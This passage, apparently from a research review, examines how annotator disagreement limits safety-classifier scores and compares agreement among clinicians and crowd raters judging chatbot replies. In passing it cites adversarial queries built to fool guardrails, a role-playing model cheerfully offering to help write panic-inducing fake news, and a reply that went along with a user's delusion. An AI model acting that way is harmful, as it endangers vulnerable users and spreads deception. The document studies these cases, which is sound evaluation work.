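The ceiling is therefore different from human agreement, although researchers have sometimes equated them. *Rule Writing or Annotation* compared seven annotators' noun-phrase markings with a reference set. Their F-measures ranged from 83.9 to 92.9, and the paper treated each annotator's score as an upper bound for any system trained on that annotator's labels. But if an annotator's mistakes are random, a system trained on enough of those labels can average the mistakes out and score higher than the annotator. James also reports other researchers' advice not to treat agreement as a hard ceiling.

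*Explainable Agreement through Simulation for Tasks with Subjective Labels* (2018) examines what an agreement of 70% implies about the best believable score. With two labels, if two random annotators agree at rate *A*, the highest accuracy a classifier can reach (the ceiling) is between *A* and (1 + √(2*A* − 1)) / 2. Agreement of 70% puts the ceiling between 70% and 82%, and agreement of 90.4% puts it between 90.4% and 94.9%. The ceiling is lowest when annotators split evenly on some items and agree completely on the rest, and highest when a minority of the same size disagrees on every item.

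In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people and a model judge graded 168 images, and the judge was about as consistent with people as they were with each other. Its kappa against individuals (in a version that gives partial credit for near misses) was between 0.53 and 0.58, and pairs of people averaged 0.53. The judge appears to outperform people when it is compared with the majority of the four, whose grade it matched 67.9% of the time, while pairs of people gave the same grade 57.6% of the time on average. This comparison favours the judge, because a majority is usually easier to match than an individual.

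### Larger panels

Benchmarks often use the majority label of a small panel. If 60% of annotators would call a reply unsafe, the majority of a new panel of three will too with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648. With 200 such contested replies out of 1,000, the best possible score is (800 + 129.6) / 1,000, or about 93%. The table shows how this maximum changes with panel size, and what it would be if annotators were evenly split on the contested replies.

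| Annotators per panel | Ceiling if 60% say unsafe | Ceiling if 50% say unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.0% | 90.0% |
| 3 | 93.0% | 90.0% |
| 5 | 93.7% | 90.0% |
| 11 | 95.1% | 90.0% |
| 101 | 99.6% | 90.0% |

These are expected scores against labels nobody has collected yet. On a particular set of three-person labels, a classifier that always agreed with the majority could easily score 92% or 94% by chance.

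Larger panels raise the best score a classifier can reach because their majority verdicts are more predictable. The 40% of annotators who would call the reply safe still disagree, and they may be right. Suppose the policy is meant to count remarks such as "Many people find 400 mg of ibuprofen helps" as information. A single annotator would then give the wrong label 60% of the time, and a panel of 101 would give it about 98% of the time. Adding annotators makes the majority more likely to be correct only if each annotator is more likely to be right than wrong and their mistakes are largely independent. Annotators who read such remarks the same way will tend to make the same mistake.

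Caban makes a similar point about tests in which AI agents deal with simulated users. Raters can agree perfectly on how well an agent did, but the scores are still misleading if the simulated users don't behave like real ones.

### Separating slips from settled opinions

Annotators sometimes contradict themselves, so some of the disagreement in a dataset comes from slips or passing doubts. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, estimate how much. They define an annotator's primary label as the one that person would give most often if they labelled the same item many times. Let *f* be the chance that any one label differs from it. Someone who labels an item twice then contradicts themselves with probability *r* = 2*f*(1 − *f*), which gives

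*f* = (1 − √(1 − 2*r*)) / 2.

With two possible labels, the share of annotators whose primary label is "unsafe" is (*p* − *f*) / (1 − 2*f*). Gordon and colleagues applied the method to online comments that Google's Jigsaw unit had paid people to rate for toxicity. On comments that split annotators about 60 to 40, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, so *f* was about 0.18. If *f* were also 0.18 for the 200 contested replies, about 65% of annotators would have "unsafe" as their primary label, and the ceiling would rise from 92% to about 93%.

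They then tested an imaginary classifier that always gives the majority's label, scoring it against individual annotators' estimated primary labels. On the Jigsaw comments, its recall was only 0.49, because about half of the "toxic" labels came from people whom the majority had outvoted. Its accuracy was 63% for judging the credibility of articles, 80% for rating adult content, and 99.7% for identifying which sense of an ambiguous word a sentence uses. A real toxicity classifier's ROC AUC (the chance that it scores a random toxic comment above a random non-toxic one) was 0.97 against majority labels but 0.73 against individuals' labels.

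The AUC figures are weaker evidence of a ceiling than Gordon and colleagues suggest. They treat their imaginary classifier's AUC of 0.73 as the highest possible, but that classifier answers only yes or no. A classifier that ranked comments by the share of annotators who find them toxic could do better. Estimating *f* by a different method raised the figure to 0.81. Gordon and colleagues' approach also gives a classifier no credit for predicting an annotator's second choice, even if that annotator would have accepted it.

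### Random and systematic differences

Random errors in test labels lower the measured score of any classifier that does better than chance. If its true accuracy is *a* and each label has an independent chance ε of being wrong, its expected measured accuracy is *a*(1 − ε) + (1 − *a*)ε. A classifier that is right 95% of the time scores 90.5% when 5% of the labels are wrong. Measured differences between classifiers also shrink, to 1 − 2ε times their true size. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for models that handle images and text, uses this factor to argue that random label errors could not have produced a gap it found. It notes, however, that errors related to the models' scores could have widened the gap.

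Random errors in training labels lower a classifier's score only slightly. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) reports that a classifier with 395 million parameters lost only 0.81 F1 points for every 10% of training labels flipped at random. With 30% of its training labels wrong, it still scored 80.6. Flips in both directions partly cancel out, so the classifier can still learn which label is more common for each kind of text.

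Systematic differences between teams do not cancel out. Suppose a team trains its annotators to call all 200 contested replies safe. The annotators now agree on everything, so kappa is 1, and a classifier can reach 100% by learning to label replies exactly as they do. But if another team has trained its annotators to call the same replies unsafe, that classifier scores only 80% on the second team's labels. The disagreement is between the two datasets, so an agreement coefficient calculated within either one doesn't measure it.

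Qwen3Guard's scores suggest that this happens in practice. Its largest model scores higher in strict mode on Aegis and in loose mode on ToxicChat. *OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025) shows the same pattern in Qwen3Guard's two smaller models, with gaps of 13 to 15 F1 points at every size. Random label errors would normally lower both modes' scores without reversing their order. The benchmarks' annotators more likely set different thresholds for what counts as unsafe, which is also Wang and Li's explanation.

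One label that Suleymanov and colleagues dispute depends on a speech act. A user asks for help with a fake news article meant to cause panic, and the model, playing a character, cheerfully offers to help. The benchmark labels the reply safe, perhaps because it doesn't contain an article. Suleymanov and colleagues consider it unsafe because agreeing to the request encourages and endorses the activity. If annotators consistently labeled such offers safe when no article was included, a classifier trained on their labels would learn to do the same.

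### How close current guardrails are to a ceiling

Many benchmarks publish only one label per item, which isn't enough to calculate a ceiling. Guardrail developers usually report F1 scores, which also depend on how common unsafe items are. In the invented dataset, a classifier that gives the majority's answer has an expected F1 of about 94 against three-person panels if 400 of the clear replies are unsafe, but about 84 if 50 are. According to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, about 7% of ToxicChat's test prompts are toxic, so a moderate amount of disagreement could keep F1 scores on it well below 100. The highest ToxicChat F1 that Wang and Li list is 82.8.

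Classifiers do worse on responses than on prompts. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports an average F1 of 92.1 for the larger version of its predecessor, which checks prompts, and 83.3 for its own classifier, which checks responses. On three benchmarks that label both, classifiers of the same size also scored lower on responses. This may be because annotators disagree more about responses, or because responses are harder to classify.

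Scores on responses vary widely between benchmarks. In *RealGuard* (2026), Llama Guard 3 has an F1 of 90.4 on XSTest and 44.9 on SafeRLHF. Wang and Li report 95.4 on SafeRLHF for their own classifier, so the labels must be fairly predictable unless that classifier had trained on similar items. Disagreement among SafeRLHF's annotators is therefore probably not the main reason for the gap. The choice of test items also matters, since Llama Guard 3 scored 88 on the 180 SafeRLHF items that Suleymanov and colleagues selected.

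*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* has a more informative comparison because it tests classifiers on the same benchmark before and after training on its labels. Nine off-the-shelf classifiers were between 45% and 77% accurate. After training, eight of them were between 87% and 89% accurate, although the largest had 15 times as many parameters as the smallest. Much of the original error therefore seems to have come from applying different rules from the benchmark's.

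The narrow range after training is consistent with a ceiling near 90%, but training on the same data could also have led the classifiers to make the same mistakes. If one annotator labelled each item and annotators split 60 to 40 on every contested item, 27.5% of the items would have to be contested for disagreement to explain an error rate of 11%. Three language models disagreed on 38% of the items, and people then settled those labels. But some of these disagreements were only about which category an unsafe item belonged to, so the share of contested items could be much smaller.

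Disagreement doesn't explain all the remaining errors. Items from ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation dataset were labelled by the same rules as the rest but kept out of training. Four of the trained classifiers had F1 scores between 37 and 66 on these items, compared with about 90 or 91 on familiar sources. On new kinds of text, these classifiers failed to apply rules they had already learned.

Some developers blame benchmark labels for some of their classifiers' errors. Suleymanov and colleagues reviewed cases where their system disagreed with the human labels and concluded that the annotators had missed a violation in several of them. Rechecking only the disagreements can raise a classifier's score but never lower it, because it leaves out cases where the classifier and the benchmark are both wrong.

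### Matching labels and preventing harm

The ceiling on label agreement doesn't limit how much harm a classifier can prevent. In the invented dataset, a classifier at the 92% ceiling disagrees with individual annotators only about replies like the ibuprofen one. A classifier that also let through 40 sets of bomb-making instructions would score 88%, only four points lower, but would be far more dangerous.

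An operator may also prevent more harm by going against the majority. Suppose 40% of annotators call a reply unsafe, which we treat as a 40% chance that it is harmful, and that allowing a harmful reply does five times as much harm as blocking a harmless one. Allowing the reply then has an expected harm of 0.4 × 5 = 2, while blocking it has an expected harm of 0.6. Blocking is better, although it matches only 40% of annotators. Artificial Analysis similarly advises operators of clinical tools and child-safety systems to prioritize catching unsafe content and accept more false alarms. Gordon and colleagues suggest that future metrics could weight each error by how much it harms the annotator.

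But the share of annotators who call a reply unsafe doesn't measure the probability of harm, and operators rarely find out what a blocked reply would have led to. They usually have to compare classifiers using labels, so a ceiling still limits the improvement they can detect. If a classifier already scores 92% on the 1,000 replies, its developer could make it much better at stopping a new kind of attack without changing that score.

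## How far clinicians and safety annotators agree

The 92% ceiling calculated above is for an invented dataset in which annotators split 60 to 40 on a fifth of the replies. Real annotators agree much more than that on some safety questions and much less on others. On chatbots' mental health replies alone, published agreement coefficients range from below zero to 0.96, and how researchers asked the question seems to explain much of the difference.

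### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Clinicians often disagree even about patients they have met. In the field trials of DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, two clinicians separately interviewed each patient, and the kappa for their diagnoses ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 across disorders. It was 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder and 0.28 for major depression. Someone rating a chatbot's reply has less information, usually a few lines from a user whose history they don't know.

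For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (2026), Jafari, Rust and colleagues asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 replies from four language models. The prompts covered ten kinds of risk and varied in how severe the symptoms were and how openly the user described them. For example, one imagined user says outright that they are drinking more, while another mentions only bad mornings and a wife's disapproving looks. The psychiatrists practised on other replies and discussed their differences in a 90-minute calibration session, then independently scored all 360 replies on eight five-point scales.

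The table gives the intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single rater, Krippendorff's alpha, and each psychiatrist's average score. On every scale 5 is the best score, so a 5 for severity of harm means the rater foresaw no harm.

| Factor | ICC | Alpha | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
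| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

By the guideline that Jafari and colleagues use, an ICC below 0.40 is poor, so agreement was poor on every factor.

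Agreement was worst on boundaries, or whether a reply makes clear what a chatbot is and when the user needs professional help. Rater C, a psychiatrist, gave 332 of the 360 replies (92%) a 2. In an interview, C explained that a reply earned a high score only if it explicitly reminded the user that they were talking to an AI and not a professional, and few replies did. Rater A was satisfied if a reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that A scored 4.

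Much of the disagreement is therefore about standards, and the wording of the scale may have contributed to it. A 2 means "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", while a 4 means that the reply states the chatbot's role clearly and recommends professional care when warranted. A reply that has no disclaimer, doesn't overstep and refers the user to a doctor matches half of each description. The psychiatrists may have resolved this ambiguity in different ways, or their disagreement may be an irreducible conflict of values, as Jafari and colleagues call it. Adding a rule on whether a disclaimer is required would have been an easy way to find out.

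A constant difference in strictness between raters is enough to make alpha negative, so the negative alpha does not establish Jafari and colleagues' further inference that when one rater scored a reply high, the others scored it low. Suppose two raters give every reply a 4 and a third gives every reply a 2, so that no rater scores any reply above another. On each reply, two of the three pairs of scores differ, a rate of 2/3. If the same scores were shuffled among all the replies, pairs would differ only 4/9 of the time, so alpha is 1 − (2/3)/(4/9) = −0.5.

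In Jafari and colleagues' rubric, a high score on the two harm scales means less danger. Rater C gave high average scores on both, so C apparently found the replies less harmful than the other raters did, but still marked them down for boundaries and empathy. Jafari and colleagues interpret C's high harm scores the opposite way, as a sign that C saw more danger. A single safe-or-unsafe label would have forced C to choose between reporting the low harm and reporting the problems with boundaries and empathy.

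Another reason the coefficients are low is that the replies were so similar. Average harm scores were between 3.9 and 4.8 out of 5, and the ICC falls when items differ little. If the raters' differences and errors contribute a variance of 0.6, the ICC is 0.20 when the replies have a variance of 0.15 and 0.80 when they have a variance of 2.4. The same psychiatrists, rating just as carefully, might have produced a much higher ICC on a set that included some very bad replies.

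### Whether suicide divided the raters most

Jafari and colleagues' raters disagreed most about replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations. Mean absolute deviation, which measures how far apart the raters' scores were, was 0.602 points for these replies and 0.598 for those that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, followed by self-harm (0.566) and delusions (0.564). The other six categories ranged from 0.495 for hopelessness to 0.461 for ADHD. These figures don't quite support the statement in the abstract that replies about suicide and self-harm divided the raters more than any other category.

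The gap of 0.004 between hallucinations and suicide is far too small to matter with 36 replies in each category. The gap of 0.137 between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant (p = 0.022), but a comparison between two categories chosen from near the extremes of ten will often look significant. Seven of the ten replies on which raters disagreed most were about suicide or self-harm, which gives some further support. The data fit the weaker claim that suicide, self-harm and psychosis all produced more disagreement than the other topics, by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale.

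Jafari and colleagues argue that neither averaging ratings nor adding annotators can resolve such disagreement. More annotators would make the averages more stable. By the standard formula for averaged ratings, reaching an ICC of 0.75 would take about 8 psychiatrists like these for active listening and about 32 for boundaries. But averaging the standards of psychiatrists A and C would produce one that neither holds, and a developer would still have to decide whether a chatbot must say that it is an AI.

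### Clinicians who agreed

Another group of clinicians agreed much more closely about suicide risk. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) is a validation study of VERA-MH, an automated safety benchmark from the mental health company Spring Health. Language models played ten users, whose suicide risk ranged from none to immediate, in 90 conversations with three chatbots. Six clinicians rated the conversations in rotation, with three rating each one.

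Three clinicians judged whether the chatbot detected possible risk, asked about it, guided the user to human care, kept the conversation supportive and respected the limits of AI. They rated each of these five dimensions as best practice, suboptimal with low potential for harm, high potential for harm, or not relevant. Alpha across all five was 0.77. The clinicians were unanimous on 336 of the 450 verdicts and split two to one on 113.

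Given the same form, GPT-4o reached an alpha of 0.81 against the clinicians' consensus, and three other models scored between 0.77 and 0.82. These figures slightly overstate agreement because they compare the models with the clinicians' majority rating. When Bentley and colleagues treated GPT-4o as one more rater, alpha was 0.76, so the model agreed with the clinicians about as well as they agreed with each other.

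When clinicians disagreed, the most common conflict was between best practice and high potential for harm, which accounted for 27.5% of disagreeing pairs. The scoring rules help explain this, because clinicians completed a 30-item form on which one serious failing was enough to earn the worst rating. Two clinicians who differed only on whether the chatbot had asked clearly about suicidal thoughts could therefore rate it at opposite ends of the scale.

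Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, got a similar result for psychosis from raters with no clinical training. With advice from psychologists and psychiatrists, they wrote seven yes-or-no questions about replies to users with delusions or hallucinations. Two raters answered all seven questions for 64 replies, with a kappa of 0.80. The two raters then settled their differences by discussion. Three language models had kappas between 0.56 and 0.75 against the resulting labels.

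The models' majority vote had a kappa of 0.97 on whether a reply failed to suggest professional help, but only 0.34 on whether it encouraged, embellished, expanded on or gave advice in line with the user's delusion. Some replies clearly go along with the delusion. When one user claimed the power to grant wishes and described enemies who looked like green shadows, Llama suggested putting up a protective barrier, "physical or metaphysical", depending on the user's powers. But an annotator might reasonably hesitate over a reply that only repeats the user's story in sympathetic terms. The two human raters had an overall kappa of 0.80, but their agreement could also have varied this much between questions.

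### Why the results differ so much

Narrower questions probably explain part of the difference. Bentley and colleagues' clinicians checked, for example, whether the chatbot had asked at least one clear, direct question about safety, while Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists judged degrees of warmth and depth. Two earlier studies that Reese and colleagues describe fit this explanation. Jared Moore and colleagues wrote a separate yes-or-no question for each prompt, and two human raters reached a kappa of 0.96. Jung In Park and colleagues used a ten-point scale with broad criteria and found very little agreement between people and model judges. But boundaries had the lowest agreement of all, even though whether a reply contains a disclaimer is a very concrete question. The psychiatrists could see whether the disclaimer was there but disagreed about whether it was necessary.

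The items also differed. Of the verdicts given by Bentley and colleagues' clinicians, 31% were best practice, 34% suboptimal and 24% high potential for harm, so the clinicians had both good and bad behaviour to distinguish. Most replies in the psychiatrists' set scored near the safe end of the harm scales.

Pooling several questions into one coefficient can also inflate it. Suppose two annotators, without reading any replies, each answer "yes" to one question for a random 90% of them and "yes" to another for a random 10%. They agree 82% of the time on each question, which is the rate expected by chance, so kappa is zero for both. If a researcher pools the two questions, half of all answers are "yes", chance agreement falls to 50%, and kappa rises to 0.64. The 0.77 and the 0.80 are pooled figures. Jafari and colleagues' pooled alpha is 0.147, although their eight separate alphas average only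 0.03. Pooling may therefore have raised the other two studies' figures, but the gap between 0.77 and 0.147 is still very large.

The working conditions also differed. Each psychiatrist made 2,880 judgements after a single calibration session, while Bentley and colleagues' clinicians rated an average of 45 conversations each and received feedback after every batch of 30. The psychiatrists scored each reply only once, so nobody knows how often they would have scored the same reply differently a second time.

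All six of Bentley and colleagues' clinicians worked for Spring Health, which had created the benchmark. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that a shared culture and shared rules for managing risk could have raised agreement. Jafari and colleagues make a related argument against longer calibration, because they think the resulting agreement could reflect a group's conformity instead of its members' professional judgement. Both concerns are reasonable. To address them, outside clinicians could apply the VERA-MH form with only its written instructions, and the three psychiatrists could apply it to their own 360 replies.

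Agreement also depends on which chatbot people are rating. Disagreement about boundaries was 0.92 points for GPT-5's replies and 0.76 for Grok-4's. In practice sessions, the clinicians in Bentley and colleagues' study were less consistent when rating chatbots that gave longer, more complicated answers. An agreement coefficient measured on one model's replies may therefore not hold for its successor.

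### Toxic comments

Researchers who study toxic language had the same problem a decade ago. In 2016, Björn Ross and colleagues asked people whether German tweets about refugees were hate speech and measured alphas below 0.3. The same year, Zeerak Waseem found that amateur annotators were more likely than feminist and anti-racist activists to label a tweet as hate speech. In 2022, Maarten Sap and colleagues found that annotators who were more conservative, or who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic and more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic.

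Later work has confirmed that annotators' backgrounds matter, but they don't explain all the inconsistency in labels. Gordon and colleagues found that people often contradict themselves on comments that divide annotators, and neither identity nor attitudes can explain why one person gives two answers to the same question. The psychiatrists' results also suggest that hiring experts won't necessarily produce consistent labels.

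### Chatbot conversations and who rates them

With a panel of three, researchers can't tell whether a split comes from the conversation or from who happened to be on the panel. In 2023, Lora Aroyo and colleagues published DICES (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety), a dataset with far more raters per conversation. One part contains 990 conversations, each rated by about 70 people from the United States and India. The other contains 350 conversations, each rated by the same 123 people in the United States. The conversations come from people trying to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies.

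With 123 raters, researchers can estimate how contested each conversation is. Suppose 40% of the population would call a conversation unsafe. The majority label of a three-person panel wouldn't show that split. In 95% of samples of 123 raters, between about 31% and 49% would say "unsafe". Researchers can also compare groups of raters, provided the groups aren't too small.

Raters disagreed substantially, in ways that their demographics systematically predicted. Christopher Homan and colleagues modelled the ratings and found that ethnicity and gender mattered in combination, with particularly strong effects among South Asian and East Asian women. Averaging across all women or all Asian raters would have partly hidden these effects. A developer who recruits mostly from one group could therefore get consistent labels that another group would dispute.

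Demographic differences in labels don't prove that the groups hold different values. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, trained a simple model of each annotator's labelling. In the DICES data, they found that safety priorities differed across demographic groups, but they also found places where annotators had misread the instructions or the policy was unclear.

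### Queries and responses in 13 languages

Guardrail benchmarks increasingly use labels from models, so it matters whether people agree with those labels. In *BABELSAFE*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from AI regulations and related policy documents in 13 language settings. Five language models judged whether each text broke a particular rule, and the researchers kept only texts on which at least four models agreed. They sampled 20 texts of each type in each language and had ten people judge each text against the same rule the models had used.

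| Type of text | Individual judgements that matched the label |
|---|---|
| Seed queries, which state a request fairly plainly | 88.1% |
| Refined queries, which place it in a professional or bureaucratic setting | 82.8% |
| Attack-enhanced queries, which add text meant to fool a guardrail | 82.8% |
| Responses | 72.6% |

A classifier that scored 100% on the responses would thus match an individual annotator less than three-quarters of the time. Near-unanimous agreement among the models evidently didn't remove the texts on which people disagree.

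The majority of the ten annotators matched the label on 82.7% of responses, compared with an average of 72.6% for individual annotators. The two figures would be equal if the annotators had always agreed with each other, so some responses must have divided them. On the other 17.3%, about 45 of the 260 sampled responses, most annotators disagreed with the models' label or the vote was tied. The models may have been wrong on these responses, or the annotators may have missed a subtle violation.

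Zhao and colleagues deliberately wrote these responses to be borderline, so the results don't show that responses in general are harder to label than queries. The safe responses engage with a harmful request and then steer away from it without using the usual refusal phrases, while the unsafe ones avoid openly malicious wording. Still, the drop from 88.1% to 82.8% among the queries suggests that a bureaucratic setting alone makes people less sure, or at least less likely to agree with the models.

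### What annotators write in their own words

Labels rarely show which question an annotator was answering. In *Just a Strange Pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues asked 637 people to rate AI-generated images from 1,000 prompts designed to provoke harmful output. Each annotator saw about 50 prompt-image pairs and could add comments. A third of the annotators wrote no comments, and the rest left 5,372.

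Many annotators judged the prompt as well as the image, despite instructions to focus on the image. "The image isn't harmful but the prompt definitely is," one wrote. Two people who agreed about everything in an image could therefore score it differently because one was rating the prompt. Other annotators counted technical flaws as harm. One took a distorted face as a sign of pain, while another dismissed the distortion in a different picture as harmless.

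The same confusion can affect text. Oesterling and colleagues point out that many safety datasets contain both a user's prompt and the assistant's response but only one label, and that annotators may judge the whole exchange even when asked to judge only the response. Inan and colleagues label the prompt and response separately, which at least makes it clear which text each label is for.

Wang and colleagues also asked annotators how harmful each image was to them and how harmful others would find it, and scored the answers from 0 to 4. Women averaged 0.98 for themselves and 1.21 for others, while men averaged 0.77 and 1.13. Black annotators' two averages differed by 0.14 points and White annotators' by 0.34. The difference between women and men in how they rated the two kinds of harm was nearly the same after the researchers removed all 350 sexual and gender-related pairs, so the many images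 that sexualised women do not seem to explain it.

Rating harm to others requires guessing who the others are. One psychiatrist in Jafari and colleagues' study had the same difficulty with chatbot replies, which required imagining the recipient: "But I might imagine a different person than you do."

Wang and colleagues report that annotators were more consistent about harm to themselves than about harm to others, but their agreement scores were 0.568 for self and 0.658 for others. A higher score normally means more agreement with the method they used, so the scores appear to contradict the reported finding. People may find it easier to agree on what would upset the public than on what upsets them personally.

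### Which figures can be compared

The table includes Flathers and colleagues' figure for sorting chatbots' treatment advice, since that task depends directly on telling a recommendation from information.

| Task | Annotators | Scale | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing patients (DSM-5 field trials) | Two clinicians per patient | Disorder present or absent | Kappa 0.20 to 0.78 |
| Rating mental health replies (Jafari and colleagues) | Three psychiatrists | Eight five-point scales | ICC 0.09 to 0.30; alpha −0.20 to 0.21, pooled 0.15 |
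| Rating suicide-risk conversations (Bentley and colleagues) | Three of six clinicians per conversation | Five dimensions, four ratings | Pooled alpha 0.77 |
| Rating replies to users with psychosis (Reese and colleagues) | Two people without clinical training | Seven yes-or-no questions | Pooled kappa 0.80 |
| Sorting treatment advice (Flathers and colleagues) | Pairs of researchers | Four labels | Alpha 0.61 |
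| Judging German tweets (Ross and colleagues) | Members of the public | Hate speech or not | Alpha below 0.3 |
| Applying AI regulations (Zhao and colleagues) | Ten people per text | Rule broken or not | 73% to 88% match with models' labels |
| Rating images for harm (Wang and colleagues) | About 32 people per image | Five-point scale | Agreement score 0.57 for self, 0.66 for others |

The pooled alphas of 0.15 and 0.77 are the most comparable pair, because both come from clinicians rating chatbots' answers on mental health. One group agreed far more than the other, but this doesn't show that suicide risk is an easier subject or that the second group had better judgement, since the rubric, items and training all differed. The kappa of 0.80 for psychosis can be compared with the 0.77 because the two coefficients usually have similar values, although yes-or-no questions leave fewer ways to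 disagree.

Zhao and colleagues' percentages aren't comparable with the other scores in the table because they measure how often people matched a model's label, with no correction for chance. If safe and unsafe labels were equally common, 88.1% would correspond to a kappa of about 0.76 and 72.6% to about 0.45, but these values would still describe agreement between people and models. Wang and colleagues' scores use a formula that nothing else in the table uses.

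Even comparable agreement coefficients are a poor guide to how well a classifier could do. Estimating that requires the underlying counts, which Bentley and colleagues provide. Pairs of their clinicians gave the same rating 83% of the time, and GPT-4o matched individual clinicians equally often. A judge that always gave the majority's rating would have matched 91.5% of the individual ratings, the highest possible share for those conversations.

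## How much of the disagreement concerns the act performed

Agreement coefficients measure how often annotators differ, but not why. Oesterling and colleagues distinguish three reasons: annotators can misunderstand the task or carry it out wrongly, the policy's wording can be ambiguous, or annotators can hold different values about what is harmful. Developers should respond to annotators' mistakes with better training and quality control, to ambiguous wording with a clearer policy, and to different values by deliberating about whose views the policy should follow. They can't tell from a majority label which response they need.

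None of these reasons obviously covers two annotators who take the same text to perform different speech acts.

### Inferring an annotator's rules from labels

Oesterling and colleagues infer each annotator's rules from the labels alone, using what they call annotator policy models. Asking annotators to explain each label would be expensive, and people often can't report accurately how they reached a judgement.

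An encoder turns each text into a list of yes-or-no features, one for each of 483 concepts, such as "weaponry", "medications" and "drug acquisition". GPT-4o helped extract these concepts from BeaverTails, a dataset of chatbot conversations with safety labels. The encoder marks a concept as present if the text is close enough to it in meaning, and a typical text has about ten. The researchers then fit a simple rule for each annotator that predicts that person's labels from the features. One version of the rule is a list of conditions. For example, the rule for GPT-4o as an annotator marked a text unsafe if it concerned weaponry, or evasion techniques, or both substances and ways of consuming drugs.

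The rules matched 71% to 83% of the labels that five language models gave. In another test, GPT-4o had instructions to treat weapons as safe in one run and drugs as safe in another, and the fitted rules reflected this difference.

Oesterling and colleagues then applied the method to the 123 people who had rated the smaller set of conversations in DICES. Some raters mistakenly judged the whole conversation instead of only the chatbot's final reply. Others marked replies unsafe because the chatbot changed the subject without correcting the user, or asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. Oesterling and colleagues attribute these labels to ambiguous policy, because the instructions didn't cover such replies. Demographic groups also differed. When a user argued that the Earth is flat and the chatbot responded with friendly talk about nature and Mount Everest, most Millennial raters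 objected and most older raters did not.

One of these group differences may have been about which speech act the chatbot performed. A chatbot suggested tea for a cough, and college-educated raters marked the reply unsafe while raters with a high school education or less marked it safe. Oesterling and colleagues say the reply "could be perceived as medical advice" and treat the split as a difference in perspective on how chatbots should behave. But both groups might think that chatbots shouldn't give medical advice, and only the college-educated raters might have taken the remark as advice. The rule that distinguished the groups doesn't show which explanation is right, because it refers to misinformation and to a model refusing the user's request, and neither fits a suggestion of tea well. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that their method shows what annotators disagree about but not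 why.

### Why these models can miss force

Oesterling and colleagues deliberately limit the features to what a text contains and leave its interpretation to each annotator's rule. This works if annotators differ only in their rules. Suppose instead that annotator *k* first decides which act a text *x* performs, *aₖ(x)*, and then applies a policy *h* to that act:

verdict of annotator *k* = *h*(*aₖ(x)*).

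Two annotators can share *h* and still give different verdicts because they hear different acts. An annotator policy model approximates the same verdict as

*fₖ*(*g(x)*),

where *g* is the encoder and *fₖ* is the annotator's rule. The encoder is the same for everyone, so the model can represent a difference in the acts heard only as a difference in rules.

Suppose two annotators label 50 replies like "Many people find 400 mg of ibuprofen helps" under a policy that permits information and prohibits recommendations. One reads them all as recommendations and marks them unsafe, while the other reads them all as information and marks them safe. If the encoder detects "medications" in every reply, the rule fitted to the first annotator's labels will treat medications as unsafe, and the rule fitted to the second's will not. A developer would conclude that the first annotator has a stricter policy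 on medicines, although the two agree about the policy and differ only in how they read the replies.

For DICES, Oesterling and colleagues used a different list of 54 concepts, some of which do name acts, such as "model: encouraging the user" and "advocacy of exclusion or removal of rights". But a language model labeled whether each concept was present, and the same label applied to all 123 raters. If the dataset had included the forum post "People like that should not be allowed in this town", the post would have counted as advocacy for every rater or for none. To detect disagreement about force, researchers would have to record which act each rater thought the text performed.

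### Whether force is a fourth source

Suppose two annotators label the forum post under a policy that permits opinions and prohibits calls to exclude a group. Both have read the policy and the post carefully. They agree that "Let's drive them out by Friday" is a call, that "I'd be happier if they moved away" is an opinion, and that the policy is right to ban calls, but they still disagree about this post. Of the three sources of disagreement, only ambiguous policy could apply, because neither annotator has made a mistake in carrying out the task and they share the relevant values.

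This disagreement can arguably be classified as ambiguity in the policy. If the policy added a rule that any statement that a group "should not be allowed" somewhere counts as a call, the two labels would match. Oesterling and colleagues' example of ambiguity is a policy that bans "offensive language" without saying whether this includes quoting it for educational purposes. That case also depends on what someone is doing with the words.

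Annotators can agree that a teacher is quoting a slur to explain it and still not know whether the policy allows that. The two annotators of the forum post know how the policy treats calls and opinions, but disagree about which one the post is. The new ruling would determine the label without resolving that disagreement, and would also cover residents who were only grumbling. Reading more of the thread might resolve it without any change to the policy. If the writer's next message was "Come to the council meeting on Tuesday and tell them", both annotators would probably read the post as a call.

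It therefore seems better to treat this as ambiguity in the text, which the list of three omits. Earlier classifications include it. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023), on online toxicity, separates problems with the comment from unclear task descriptions. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, describes a scheme by Sandri and colleagues with four sources: sloppy annotation, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity. A dispute about force could come from missing information, if further context would resolve it, or otherwise from ambiguity.

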